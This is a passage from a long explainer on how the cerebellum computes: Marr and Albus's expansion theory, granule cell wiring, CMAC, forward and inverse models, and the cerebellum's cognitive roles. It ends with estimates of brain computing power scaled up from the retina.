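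### A problem that expansion solves

Albus illustrates the benefit of expansion with the "exclusive or" problem, in which a cell should fire when exactly one of two inputs is active. A point neuron that receives the two inputs directly can't solve it, whatever their weights.

Now there are five granule cells in between, and each input pattern activates different ones. The table uses Albus's patterns. All weights start at 1, and the threshold is 0.5.

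| Inputs | Active granule cells | Should the cell fire? | Total before learning | Total after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 1 | No | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 3 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 2 and 5 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 1 1 | 4 | No | 1 | 0 |

At first the cell fires for all four patterns. When it wrongly fires for 0 0, the error signal lowers the weight from granule cell 1 to zero (with η and e both equal to 1). When it wrongly fires for 1 1, the error signal does the same to the weight from granule cell 4. Responses to the other two patterns don't change because those patterns use different granule cells. The cell now responds correctly to all four patterns after two corrections, both of which only weakened synapses.

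The example works well because no two patterns share a granule cell. In the real cerebellum many do, and correcting the response to one context can spoil the response to another. Albus therefore expected only about 1% of granule cells to be active at once, so that each would take part in only 1% of contexts. Twenty mossy fibres, each either on or off, have about a million possible patterns. If they feed 2,000 granule cells and exactly 20 of those fire at a time, the granule cells have more than 10⁴⁰ possible patterns. Albus simulated a network of this size and found that two very similar inputs produced clearly different granule cell patterns.

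### How much one Purkinje cell can store

Marr calculated how many contexts a Purkinje cell could learn before it began to respond to contexts it had never learned. He assumed that each of its 200,000 synapses is either strengthened or not, and that the cell is reliable until 70% of them have been strengthened. If every context activates *n* parallel fibres at random, the number of contexts *x* is the largest that satisfies

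(1 − *n*/200,000)ˣ > 0.3

A cell can store 480 contexts if each one activates 500 fibres, but only 47 if each activates 5,000. Marr thought the typical capacity was probably above 200 contexts.

Capacity therefore depends on keeping granule cell activity low, and Marr and Albus proposed that Golgi cells do this. Marr estimated that about 7,000 mossy fibres can influence one Purkinje cell. When 100 of them are active, nearly 13,000 of its granule cells have at least one active input, but only about 320 have two or more. When 500 are active, about 8,100 granule cells have at least two active inputs and about 500 have three. Golgi cells could limit how many granule cells fire by raising the threshold for firing as the input grows. *Cerebellar microcircuits enable robust evidence-based decisions* supports this part of the theory with a simulation. When the model received overlapping evidence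 for turning left or right, stronger Golgi inhibition made the granule cell patterns sparser and easier to tell apart.

Under Marr's assumptions, at one bit per synapse, a Purkinje cell needs 25 kilobytes of memory and all 30.5 million of them need about 0.8 terabytes. These figures are rough because real synapses probably have more than two strengths. To simulate one Purkinje cell with its 200,000 granule cells, Tyrrell and Willshaw (1992) had to settle some details that Marr had left open in his theory.

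Adding granule cells can't solve every problem of this kind. *Processing of Multi-dimensional Sensorimotor Information in the Spinal and Cerebellar Neuronal Circuitry* points out that the number needed to cover all combinations of inputs grows exponentially with the number of independent inputs. If covering ten values of one signal takes ten granule cells, covering every combination of ten values for each of six signals takes a million. Even 69 billion cells can cover only a small fraction of the combinations that thousands of mossy fibres could produce.

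### Why granule cells have about four inputs

A granule cell with more inputs could detect more specific combinations, but it would also share more inputs with its neighbours. Suppose each cell can connect to any of 20 nearby rosettes. With one input per cell, there are only 20 ways to wire a cell. With four, there are 4,845 ways, and two cells wired at random share 0.8 inputs on average. With ten, there are 184,756 ways, but two cells share five inputs on average, half of each cell's total, so they often fire together.

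In 2017 Ashok Litwin-Kumar and colleagues calculated how many inputs each granule cell should have for activity across the whole population to be most varied. The answer was close to the four that real cells have. They also found that cells with many inputs would do better if an error signal could train the input synapses as well. The small number of inputs is therefore indirect evidence that error signals don't train these synapses.

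Other models support the same conclusion. In *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding*, a few connections per granule cell gave the best sparse code that still preserved the information in the input. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* extends the result from sorting random patterns to learning smooth relationships, such as those needed to control a limb. A small number of inputs per granule cell was best for every task tested, but the best fraction of active granule cells varied from task to task. This variation may help explain why granule cells in awake mice seem more active than Marr and Albus expected.

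### Silent synapses

Most synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells seem to have no measurable effect. *Ultrastructural effects of sleep and wake on the parallel fiber synapses* describes an experiment on brain slices in which only 7% of the stimulated granule cells produced a response in the Purkinje cell. Anatomical counts had suggested that about 54% would. At least 80% of the synapses were therefore silent or too weak to detect. In a later study of slices, the figure was above 70% in both young and adolescent mice.

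*Silent Synapses, LTP, and the Indirect Parallel-Fibre Pathway* models a Purkinje cell that receives about 170,000 inputs, most of them irrelevant to the task. An irrelevant input adds only noise, so a well-trained cell might have most of its synaptic weights at or near zero. But an excitatory synapse can't become negative if the cell later needs that input to reduce its firing. The model therefore needs a second route, through inhibitory basket and stellate cells.

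If only 10% to 20% of the synapses work, about 10¹² connections affect the cerebellum's output at any one time, rather than 7 × 10¹². A program that only had to run a trained cerebellum could leave out the silent synapses. But silent synapses can become active again, and in the learning rule, a synapse's weight can change whenever its granule cell fires, even if the weight is currently zero. A program that also had to learn would therefore need to keep track of the silent synapses or have some way of finding the useful ones later.

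### Wiring that is not quite random

Marr assumed that granule cells connect to mossy fibres at random. He suspected this was false, and regretted having no data for a better assumption. Researchers can now check his assumption by cutting brain tissue into extremely thin slices, photographing each with an electron microscope, and using software to trace the cells from slice to slice.

In *Structured connectivity in the cerebellum enables noise-resilient pattern separation*, Nguyen, Thomas and colleagues (2021) reconstructed more than 5,500 neurons and analysed more than 150,000 synapses from 1,176 slices of the middle of a mouse's cerebellum. *Nature* published the paper in 2022 as *Structured cerebellar connectivity supports resilient pattern separation*. Granule cells had 4.38 dendrites on average, close to the number in the theory. But pairs of granule cells shared two or more rosettes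 more often than a random model predicted, even one that accounted for distance. The most connected third of the rosettes also connected to four times as many granule cells as the least connected third.

Parallel fibres also connected to Purkinje cells selectively, forming a synapse at only 49% of the places where they touched one, whereas many models assume that they always do. Neighbouring Purkinje cells fell into groups whose inputs were slightly more similar than expected by chance.

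Nguyen and colleagues then simulated the effects of these departures from randomness. They measured in how many independent ways the granule cells' activity could vary. By this measure, the real wiring did worse than random wiring for very different inputs, but better for similar inputs because granule cells with inputs in common amplified small differences. The real wiring may therefore make fine distinctions more reliable while reducing total capacity somewhat.

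*Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells* (Han, Meral and Lichtman, 2026) found the opposite pattern in a region at the side of a mouse's cerebellum. The 53 granule cells studied had 4.00 inputs each and shared rosettes less often than a random model predicted. Han and colleagues suggest that the wiring may differ between regions. They also found that 13 of the cells had a strong bias toward one of two molecular types of rosette, though about 10 would pass their cut-offs by chance.

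The result about sharing is weaker than it looks. The random model used the positions of the same 166 rosettes that the 53 cells were connected to, so each real rosette had at least one of those cells attached. If the cells' 212 connections had fallen on these rosettes at random, about 46 rosettes would have received none, and the others would have had more granule cells in common than the real ones did. The comparison could therefore show less sharing than the model predicts even if the cells had connected at random. Nguyen and colleagues traced all the rosettes and granule cells in a larger block, so their evidence is stronger.

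In their data, each granule cell dendrite received about 10 separate synapses from its one rosette. If people resemble mice, the human cerebellum has about 3 × 10¹² synapses between mossy fibres and granule cells, rather than the 3 × 10¹¹ obtained by counting one per dendrite. However, the ten synapses receive the same spike at the same time, so a program could treat them as a single connection.

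### Learning at other sites

Marr predicted that only the synapses from parallel fibres to Purkinje cells would change in the cerebellar cortex. Albus, however, expected the parallel fibres' synapses on basket and stellate cells to change too. *Challenging Marr's theory of the cerebellum* (2016) concludes that learning in the circuit doesn't depend only on long-term depression controlled by climbing fibres. Nguyen and colleagues note that learning at the synapses between mossy fibres and granule cells could have produced the wiring they found.

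Marr argued against learning at the granule cells. He reasoned that each granule cell connects to at least 300 Purkinje cells, each of which learns about 200 contexts, so almost every mossy fibre synapse will be useful to some Purkinje cell at some time, and there is nothing to gain by switching it on or off. This argument works if a synapse has only two states, but it doesn't rule out gradual changes that make some inputs count for more than others. The lower modern estimate of 80 to 100 Purkinje cells per granule cell also weakens it somewhat.

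*Challenging Marr's theory of the cerebellum* argues that Purkinje cells don't simply add up their inputs, and that granule cells and the inhibitory cells connected to them also process the timing of spikes. The equations above don't include time. To learn when to act, a Purkinje cell needs granule cells whose activity changes from moment to moment, even when the mossy fibre input stays the same. Sanger (2019) proposes a different role for Purkinje cells, in which they select the mossy fibre signals that pass through the deep nuclei to the cerebral cortex in compressed form.

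The basic arrangement is still many small cells feeding a few large ones that learn, but these complications make it unsafe to assume that all of the cerebellum's learning is in a single set of weights.

### What a program could leave out

If the theory is right, running and training the cerebellum takes few operations beyond those needed to process the spikes. Suppose each climbing fibre fires twice a second and changes the synapses that were active in the previous 100 milliseconds. If granule cells fire 0.5 times a second, about 5% of a Purkinje cell's 200,000 synapses, or 10,000, change each time the climbing fibre fires. Across 30.5 million Purkinje cells, this is 6 × 10¹¹ changes per second, about a fifth of the number of spikes that granule cells send to Purkinje cells.

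A program that simulates a fixed, random expansion also doesn't need to store a wiring diagram, because it can generate the same random connections from a formula whenever it needs them. This would save about 0.5 terabytes, since there are 3 × 10¹¹ granule cell inputs and it takes 13 bits to identify which of 7,000 mossy fibres each one comes from. The program would still have to store the synapses on the Purkinje cells, which would fill about 7 terabytes at one byte each. A smaller expansion would save much more, because leaving out a granule cell also removes its synapses on the Purkinje cells.

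In 1975 Albus turned his theory into a robot controller called the cerebellar model articulation controller (CMAC). Suppose its two inputs are a joint's position and speed, each with 100 possible values. CMAC could cover the 100 × 100 possible combinations with eight coarse grids, each shifted slightly from the others, and store one weight for every grid square. Any input falls in exactly one square of each grid, so the program looks up eight weights and adds them. To learn, it compares the total with the correct answer and spreads the correction over the same eight weights.

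The grid squares act as the granule cells. If they are eight values wide, changing one input by one step changes only one of the eight active squares, so similar inputs get similar answers. Inputs that are far apart share no squares and don't interfere with each other. The program has about 1,350 weights, but it calculates the addresses of the eight it needs, so it never has to check whether the rest are inactive.

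CMAC suits problems with few inputs. With ten inputs instead of two, the same grids would have about 10¹² squares. Albus reduced the memory needed by letting many squares share one memory location, which works if the robot uses only a small part of the grid. A Purkinje cell indirectly receives input from thousands of mossy fibres, which makes the problem much harder unless most of those fibres carry overlapping information. CMAC therefore shows that a program can do some of the cerebellum's work without simulating granule cells, but not that a program can do all of that work this way.

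Some evidence suggests that the real expansion has more granule cells than necessary. In simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, connecting a Purkinje cell to only half of the available granule cells reduced the variety of the patterns it received by about 5%. This figure describes the cell's input, not how well an animal would move, so it can't be converted directly into a lower estimate of the computing power needed.

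If the synapses from mossy fibres onto granule cells change with learning, a program has to store and adjust each one. These synapses are only about 4% as numerous as those on Purkinje cells. But mossy fibres fire much more often than granule cells, so the two sets of synapses carry similar numbers of spikes, and learning that depends on spikes could take about as much computation in each. More importantly, the program could no longer replace the granule cells with an arbitrary expansion without losing what they had learned.

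Wiring can be non-random without being learned. If the extra sharing follows a general rule of growth, a program can still generate the connections by using that rule. A single electron-microscope image of an adult brain can't show whether growth or learning produced the wiring. Comparing animals can help, because what they have learned should differ more than how they have grown. Valera, Binda and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotyped spatial patterns of functional synaptic connectivity in the cerebellar cortex*, mapped which areas of granule cells influence Purkinje cells in mice. The maps were consistent and predictable from one mouse to another, though activity could adjust them. At that scale, much of the wiring seems to follow a rule that a program could reproduce. No similar comparison between animals exists for the individual connections from mossy fibres to granule cells, where generating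 the wiring from a rule would save the most.

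## What the cerebellum does in control and thought

Marr and Albus explained how a Purkinje cell could learn to recognise a pattern, but not what the cerebellum uses this ability for. The computing power a program would need to do the cerebellum's job depends on what that job is. Researchers best understand its role in movement, where it seems to compensate for signals that arrive too late.

### Why late feedback makes a hand overshoot

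*Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria* gives delays of about 50 to 400 milliseconds between sensing a movement and correcting it. A fast reach can be half over before sensory feedback from its start can help correct it.

Suppose a hand has to move 20 centimetres to a cup, and every 100 milliseconds a controller moves it by half the distance that seems to remain. If the controller gets the hand's position without delay, the hand moves 10 centimetres, then 5, then 2.5, and settles at the cup. If the position information is 200 milliseconds old, the first three corrections all use the hand's starting position, so each moves it 10 centimetres, and after 300 milliseconds the hand is 10 centimetres past the cup.

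| Time (ms) | Position with no delay (cm) | Position with a 200 ms delay (cm) | Position with the delay and a poor prediction (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 15 | 20 | 17.5 |
| 300 | 17.5 | 30 | 23.1 |
| 400 | 18.8 | 35 | 24.8 |
| 600 | 19.7 | 30 | 22.4 |
| 800 | 19.9 | 15 | 19.4 |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 8.8 | 19.1 |

The delayed hand swings past the cup, comes back too far, and takes several seconds to settle. A controller that moved the hand by only a tenth of the apparent distance each time would avoid overshooting, but the hand would still be about 5 centimetres short after a second.

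A better solution is to predict where the hand is now. The controller can record the movements it ordered in the last 200 milliseconds and add them to the old position. If the hand moves exactly as ordered, the result is its true position, and the reach is the same as with no delay. The last column of the table shows a prediction that counts only half of the recent movement. The hand still overshoots, but by 5 centimetres instead of 15.

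People with cerebellar damage make errors like these. During the First World War, the neurologist Gordon Holmes examined soldiers with gunshot wounds to the cerebellum. They could start a movement normally, but the limb often didn't slow down until it had reached or passed its target. *Consensus Paper. Cerebellar Reserve* compares the instability of delayed feedback control to ataxia, the clumsiness that follows cerebellar damage.

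### Forward and inverse models

In *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, Kawato and Cortese (2021) define an internal model as a neural network in the brain that simulates part of the external world, including the body. A forward model takes a copy of a command to the muscles and predicts the resulting movement and sensations. An inverse model takes a desired movement and calculates the command that would produce it. In the cup example, a forward model predicts where the hand is now, while an inverse model would supply a command for the whole reach before it began.

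Forward models are easier to learn than inverse models because the error is the difference between the predicted outcome and the sensory feedback that arrives later. For an inverse model, that feedback might show that the hand stopped 3 centimetres short, but not which muscle commands would have been right.

In 1987 Mitsuo Kawato and colleagues proposed a solution called feedback-error learning. Two controllers work together, and the muscles receive the sum of their commands:

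u = u_inverse + u_feedback

change in wⱼ = η × u_feedback × gⱼ

The feedback controller reacts to errors as they are sensed. Its command, u_feedback, is already in terms of muscles, so it can serve as an approximate error signal for the inverse model. As in the earlier learning rule, wⱼ is a synaptic weight, gⱼ is the activity of its input and η is the learning rate. In the cerebellum, climbing fibres would carry u_feedback.

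Suppose it takes 10 units of force to hold a cup at a certain height, and the inverse model supplies 6. The hand sinks before the feedback controller adds the missing 4 units. If the model then raises its command by half of the feedback command, it supplies 8 units next time, then 9, then 9.5, and the feedback controller adds less each time.

According to Kawato and Cortese, mathematicians have proved that the method converges, and engineers have used it in robots. Recordings from monkeys as their eyes followed a moving scene also support it. The Purkinje cells' inputs represented the movement of the image, while their ordinary spikes matched the commands needed to move the eyes.

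It's hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an animal has a forward or an inverse model. A diagram in *How the credit assignment problems in motor control could be solved* shows how a forward model in a loop with a controller can act as an inverse model. Kawato thinks that different parts of the cerebellum learn different kinds of model. According to *Cerebellar Functions Beyond Movement and Learning*, the prevailing view is that the cerebellum's main role is forward prediction.

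The output of the cerebellar cortex doesn't always fit either definition. Researchers who recorded from marmosets during rapid eye movements found that mossy fibres carried a copy of the motor command and the location of the target. As a group, the Purkinje cells signalled when to slow the eye down. This signal is a command, but timing it correctly seems to require predicting how far the eye has moved.

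### Three learning experiments

In eyeblink conditioning, an experimenter plays a tone and then blows a puff of air at an animal's eye. At first the animal blinks only at the puff, but after many repetitions it starts to close its eye after the tone, in time for the puff. In *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?*, Diedrichsen and McDougle (2026) describe how the circuit could learn this. The tone activates mossy fibres and the puff activates climbing fibres. Different granule cells respond to the tone with different time courses, so the pattern of active cells changes from moment to moment. A Purkinje cell learns the pattern that comes just before the puff and reduces its firing when that pattern appears, which lets the deep nuclei trigger the blink.

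Imaging studies have found that after a cue, the activity of many granule cells gradually rises or falls, sometimes for seconds and at different rates in different cells. These ramps appeared only during training. If learning shapes them inside the cerebellum, the granule cells are not the fixed expansion that Marr and Albus described. Changes in the mossy fibre signals could also explain the ramps.

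When the head turns, the vestibulo-ocular reflex turns the eyes the other way to keep the image still on the retina. Vision is too slow to guide this movement, so the reflex relies on signals from the balance organs of the inner ear. Experimenters can disrupt the reflex with magnifying lenses. If the lenses double the apparent movement of the scene, the eyes have to turn twice as far. At first the image slips across the retina, and climbing fibres carry this error to a small part of the cerebellum called the flocculus. With practice, the reflex grows stronger and the slip decreases.

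Researchers used both tasks to test whether learning depends on long-term depression, the weakening of parallel fibre synapses. In 2011 Martijn Schonewille and colleagues found that mice engineered to lack long-term depression learned both tasks normally. But in 2014 Anzai and Nagao reported that a drug that blocks long-term depression impaired adaptation of the eye reflex in marmosets. In 2016 another group found that the engineered mice still had long-term depression under some conditions. There is therefore good evidence that the cerebellum learns these tasks, but not that this learning depends on a single type of synaptic change.

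In experiments on reaching, people wear prism glasses that shift everything they see to one side. They first miss the target in the direction of the shift, but miss by less on each attempt. When they take the glasses off, they miss in the other direction, which shows that the brain has changed its commands. People with degenerative disease of the cerebellum or some cerebellar strokes adapt less well. In monkeys, some adaptation remained after damage confined to the cerebellum's arm area and one other region, and only damage to many regions abolished it.

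In monkeys, climbing fibres also signal how far a reach has missed. To test whether such signals drive the learning, researchers electrically stimulated the red nucleus, a relay on the way to the climbing fibres, just after each reach. The monkey's reaches missed by more from one attempt to the next, always in the same direction.

The cerebral cortex seems to select the errors that the cerebellum learns from. In another experiment, the hand missed its target by the same distance either because of a prism or because the target had jumped. One area of the parietal cortex, which passes errors on to the cerebellum, signalled only the misses caused by the prism. A simulation of only the cerebellum would therefore omit part of the computation behind this learning.

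*The illusion of internal models in biological movement* (2025) argues that none of this requires internal models, and that cerebellar damage causes the same faults by disrupting the timing of movements or the use of feedback. *Modeling framework disentangles cerebellar mechanisms in speech feedback control* (2026) tested several of these explanations together. Adults with cerebellar degeneration correct their speech abnormally when they hear their own voice altered as they speak. In a computer model, changes to internal modelling, timing, and the combination of information from different senses explained most of the difference from healthy speakers. A change in one could partly offset a change in another, so different combinations of changes may produce the same behaviour.

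In 2019 Hirokazu Tanaka and colleagues analysed recordings from cells in the cerebellum of a monkey that was tracking a target with its wrist. A simple weighted sum of mossy fibre activity reproduced the Purkinje cells' activity well, and adding nonlinear terms didn't improve the match. The cerebellum's output also predicted the mossy fibre input it received a moment later, as expected of a forward model. For this movement, a program could apparently compute Purkinje cell activity directly from mossy fibre activity, without simulating the granule cells in between. However, the result comes from one practised movement, and the granule cells may matter more for learning new movements or keeping different skills separate.

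### How few trials learning takes

Kawato and Cortese point out that animals often learn new movements in only a few hundred trials. They estimate that a microzone, a group of Purkinje cells with related climbing fibre inputs, has at least 10,000 Purkinje cells and 10⁹ synapses that can change. If a microzone needed one training example per synapse and received one every second, learning would take more than 30 years.

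They suggest that the brain makes learning easier by dividing problems into modules and working with simplified descriptions of them. A single skill may therefore depend on far fewer independent quantities than there are synapses, and a program might need to adjust only those quantities. The argument is only suggestive because, in newer learning theory prompted by the success of large artificial networks, the number of examples needed for learning depends less closely on the number of weights.

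### Doya's division of labour

The roboticist and neuroscientist Kenji Doya argues in *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?* (1999) that brain structures differ more in how they learn than in what they are for. In his account, which applies to both movement and thought, the cerebellum does supervised learning, in which each output gets its own error signal. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, do reinforcement learning, in which a single number indicates how good the outcome was. The cerebral cortex does unsupervised learning, which finds regularities in its inputs without a teaching signal.

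Doya's evidence for the cerebellum was its wiring and the errors that climbing fibres carry. For the basal ganglia, it was neurons that release the chemical dopamine. These neurons seem to signal the error in a prediction of reward:

δ = r + γV(now) − V(before)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the total reward expected from a given situation, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a tone always comes before juice worth 1 unit, and γ is 1. Before learning, V is 0 at the tone, so δ is 1 when the juice arrives. After learning, the tone raises V from 0 to 1, so δ is 1 at the tone and 0 when the juice arrives. If the juice doesn't come, δ is −1. Dopamine neurons respond to the unexpected juice before learning and to the tone afterward.

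Since then, researchers have found reward signals in the cerebellum too. *Cerebellar Prediction and Feeding Behaviour* describes an experiment in which mice made a movement to get a reward. Some granule cells responded when the reward arrived, some when it failed to arrive, and some while the mouse was waiting. These responses developed as the mice learned. *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development* notes that the experiment could not fully separate the effects of the reward from those of the licking that went with it.

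*A cerebellar granule cell–climbing fiber computation* (2024) reports recordings from both types of input to the Purkinje cells in 20 mice. During the 1.1-second delay before the reward, 34% of granule cells were active, but only 4% of climbing fibres were. When the reward came, 10% of granule cells and 50% of climbing fibres became active. This fits the standard account of the circuit, though the teaching signal is unusual. The granule cells provide activity that spans the delay, and the climbing fibres mark the event to predict.

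In a preprint from Mark Wagner's group, *Cerebellar circuits anticipate dopamine rewards*, Filio, Otchere and colleagues (2026) removed the need for licking by training mice to push for a reward of dopamine delivered directly into the brain. Many granule cells were active until the dopamine arrived, and their activity stretched to fit a wait of one or two seconds. Most climbing fibres fired just after it arrived. Untrained mice also learned to make a modest number of pushes when the only "reward" was stimulation of their climbing fibres. This is better evidence of reinforcement learning than recordings alone, because it shows that climbing fibre activity can encourage an action.

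However, climbing fibres don't signal reward as Doya's formula would predict. Larry, Yarkoni and colleagues (2019), in *Cerebellar climbing fibers encode expected reward size*, found that monkeys' climbing fibres fired more after a cue for a large reward than after a cue for a small one, but that their response when the reward arrived did not depend on its size. In several experiments on rodents, the fibres fired more after any surprise, good or bad, whereas δ would be positive for a good surprise and negative for a bad one. *Cerebellar climbing fibers multiplex movement and reward signals* (2023) found that the reward signals were mixed with movement signals and did not look like reward prediction.

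There is also anatomical evidence against treating the basal ganglia and cerebellum as separate systems. *The basal ganglia and the cerebellum* (Bostan and Strick, 2018) reviews evidence that the two structures have connections that bypass the cerebral cortex. Doya himself later co-wrote a review, Caligiore, Pezzulo and colleagues' *Consensus Paper*, on how the cerebellum, basal ganglia and cortex work together.

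These findings are consistent with a weaker version of Doya's idea, that a Purkinje cell can learn to predict whatever its climbing fibre signals, whether that is a movement error, a puff of air or a reward. The dispute makes little difference to estimates of computing power, because a program has to make the same number of changes to synapses whatever the signal means.

### Loops with the prefrontal cortex

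In monkeys, parts of the cerebellum receive signals from the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and working memory, and send signals back to it. Peter Strick and his colleagues found this by tracing connections with the rabies virus, which passes backwards from neuron to neuron across synapses. Anatomists had previously thought that the cerebellum received signals from much of the cerebral cortex but sent signals back only to the primary motor cortex.

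Researchers can't use the virus in people, so they look for parts of the cerebellum and cortex whose activity rises and falls together in brain scans. Diedrichsen and McDougle conclude from such maps that most of the human cerebellum is probably not involved in movement. Motor regions take up about the same share of the cerebellum as of the cortex. Regions linked to planning and working memory take up a larger share of the cerebellum than of the cortex, and regions linked to vision take up a smaller share.

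They also report that the pathway into these loops has about 40 million axons, which leave the cortex through the brainstem. Most of these axons have branches to the cells that give rise to mossy fibres. The cerebellum has 69 billion granule cells, or about 1,700 for each axon. Its large share of the brain's neurons therefore comes from expanding its input, not from receiving an unusually large amount of it.

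### The cognitive-affective syndrome

In 1998 Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman described a pattern of mental difficulties in 20 patients with cerebellar damage. *Schmahmann's syndrome* (Manto and Mariën, 2015) lists four groups of symptoms: poor planning, abstract reasoning and working memory; trouble with spatial tasks; flattened emotions or inappropriate behaviour; and language problems such as ungrammatical speech. These symptoms usually come from damage to the posterior lobe, while damage to the anterior lobe mainly affects movement.

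Later studies of larger groups have confirmed the pattern. *The Cerebellar Cognitive Affective Syndrome*, a meta-analysis, found clear deficits in groups of patients with damage only to the cerebellum. The tests that best separated them from healthy people included verbal fluency (naming as many words of a certain kind as possible in a set time) and copying patterns with blocks. Because these tests also depend on quick speech or steady hands, a movement disorder could account for some of the difference.

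Clinicians can now test for the syndrome with a ten-item scale. According to the trial protocol *Cerebellar transcranial direct current stimulation in spinocerebellar ataxia type 3 (SCA3-tDCS)*, failing one item counts as a possible case, two as probable, and three or more as definite. The "possible" category may include many healthy people. If each item had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of healthy people would fail at least one item, but only about 1% would fail three or more.

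Movement problems can't explain all the deficits, because some patients have cognitive symptoms without significant motor ones. Similarly, in an experiment on monkeys, damage to the lower part of the dentate nuclei, which relay output from the cerebellum, impaired working memory and the ability to switch rules. The monkeys' manual dexterity and object recognition remained normal.

### One computation for many tasks

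Schmahmann calls the underlying problem "dysmetria of thought", after the medical term for movements that miss their target. He proposes that the cerebellum applies a single computation, the universal cerebellar transform, to all the signals it receives. It would then regulate the speed and consistency of thoughts just as it regulates the speed and accuracy of movements. *Cerebellar syndromes* (2025) identifies the shared fault as a failure to predict outcomes. On this view, a forward model that predicts the next position of a hand could equally predict the next word in a sentence.

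The main evidence is the uniform wiring of the cerebellar cortex. In preliminary brain scans, differences in tissue structure correlated with differences in function across the cerebral cortex, but not across the cerebellum. There is also some evolutionary evidence. The cerebellum became unusually large independently in elephants, bats, crows and some electric fish, and the abilities involved range from controlling a trunk to sensing electric fields.

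Shogo and Keiko Ohmae tested the idea for language with an artificial network. They arranged three layers of units and feedback connections to resemble the cerebellum, and trained the network to predict the next word in a sentence. The layer that represented Purkinje cells also learned to distinguish subjects, verbs and objects without being trained to. The experiment shows that a circuit of this general form can learn some grammar from prediction alone, but other kinds of network trained to predict words also pick up grammar, so it doesn't show that the cerebellum learns grammar this way.

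The theory would simplify a compute estimate. If the whole cerebellum does one computation, a program that efficiently imitates its motor regions could do the same for the other regions, given different inputs and learned weights. But Diedrichsen and McDougle point out that after decades nobody has stated the computation precisely enough to test. They also cite growing evidence that the circuit and its connections to the cortex differ between regions. They think asking for a single function of the cerebellum may be like asking for a single function of the neocortex, and they recommend studying each loop separately.

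### A modest or indirect part

Brain scans show cerebellar activity in most mental tasks, but this doesn't establish that the cerebellum contributes to them. Diedrichsen and McDougle explain that the scans probably measure mossy fibre input and granule cell activity, not Purkinje cell output. When the cortex works on a problem, the cerebellum receives signals from it and appears active, whether or not it sends back anything useful.

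Recent studies of language show the same difficulty. *A bias-accounting meta-analytic approach refines and expands the cerebellar behavioral topography* (2025) pooled earlier scans and found consistent language activity on the left side of the cerebellum in one of its two databases. Most researchers expect this activity mainly on the right. *From Contrasts to Representations* (2026) concludes that the cerebellum is probably part of the core language network but that its contribution is still unclear.

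*The cerebellum specializes for language* (2026) describes a participant, EG, in whom one side of the cerebellum specialised for language despite lacking its normal input from the opposite side of the neocortex. This seems to be evidence against the idea that cerebellar activity merely copies the usual input, but some fibres reach the cerebellum from the same side of the cortex and could have carried language signals.

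Experiments that interfere with the cerebellum are more informative. Suppressing part of the right cerebellum with magnetic pulses affects people's ability to predict words. In mice, disrupting the cerebellum's output during a pause before a movement disturbed the cortical activity that held the plan, without impairing the movement. A similar disruption affected decisions based on evidence that built up over time. The cerebellum contributes to these tasks in cooperation with the cortex. *Cerebellar microcircuits enable robust evidence-based decisions through cortico–cerebellar coupling* models one possible arrangement, in which the cerebellum keeps early evidence from counting too much while the cortex prevents indecision.

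The cerebellum's importance to thinking also seems to change with age. Damage around birth can seriously impair language and mental development, and some children stop speaking after surgery on the cerebellum. The same damage in an adult usually has much milder effects. The cerebral cortex shows the opposite pattern, since children often recover language after damage that would leave an adult with lasting problems.

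One explanation is that the cerebellum helps to set up circuits in the developing cortex, which later need it less. If so, much of its contribution to thought counts toward the compute needed to train an adult mind, and an estimate of the compute needed to run one could include less of the cerebellum. Diedrichsen and McDougle doubt that this explanation is complete. Damage to the cerebellum's motor regions causes severe ataxia in adults as well as children, so even a fully trained cortex can't easily take over the work of those regions.

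## Estimates scaled up from one part of the brain

The functional method, as Carlsmith calls it, estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from one part of the brain instead of adding up the computing power needed for its cells. The estimator picks a part whose job a computer can already do, finds how many operations per second the computer uses, and multiplies that by how many times larger the whole brain is than the part. The method assumes that the program does everything the part does, and that the rest of the brain needs as much computing power for its size.

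Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight than those based on cells and synapses, because both assumptions are doubtful for the parts of the brain people have used. But he treats estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low.

### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its 100 million neurons turn an image into signals that leave through the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, and Moravec treated its signal as the detection of an edge or a movement there. Robot vision programs took about 100 computer instructions for each such detection, and he judged that the retina processes about ten images per second:

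10⁶ fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

He estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. The Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* quotes another version in which he compared weights. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the retina's 0.02 grams of processing circuitry, so he calculated 7.5 × 10¹³ instructions per second and rounded it to 10¹⁴.

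Scaling by neurons gives a much lower total. Moravec's program uses 10 instructions per second for each neuron in the retina. The brain has 860 times as many neurons as the retina, so at the same rate it would need 8.6 × 10¹¹ instructions per second. The two results differ because the retina's neurons are tiny and tightly packed. On Moravec's figures, a gram of retina has 5 billion neurons, 11 times as many as a gram of cerebellum. His total allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron in the brain. He accepted that even this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, but his estimate was for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

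The figure for the retina itself is probably too low. Carlsmith points out that besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day. People can't tell individual images apart above about ten per second, but can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. Processing 50 images per second would multiply Moravec's figure by five.

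More recent models are trained on recordings of the retina's responses. Carlsmith describes a three-layer artificial network whose predictions for natural scenes had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recorded responses. The retina's responses to a repeated scene are consistent only to about 0.8, so a better model could improve on this only slightly. But such networks had been used only on small black-and-white images from a narrow range of scenes, and they didn't adapt to changing light. Scaling some of them up to the whole brain gives a higher total than Moravec's, though Carlsmith considers this very weak evidence.

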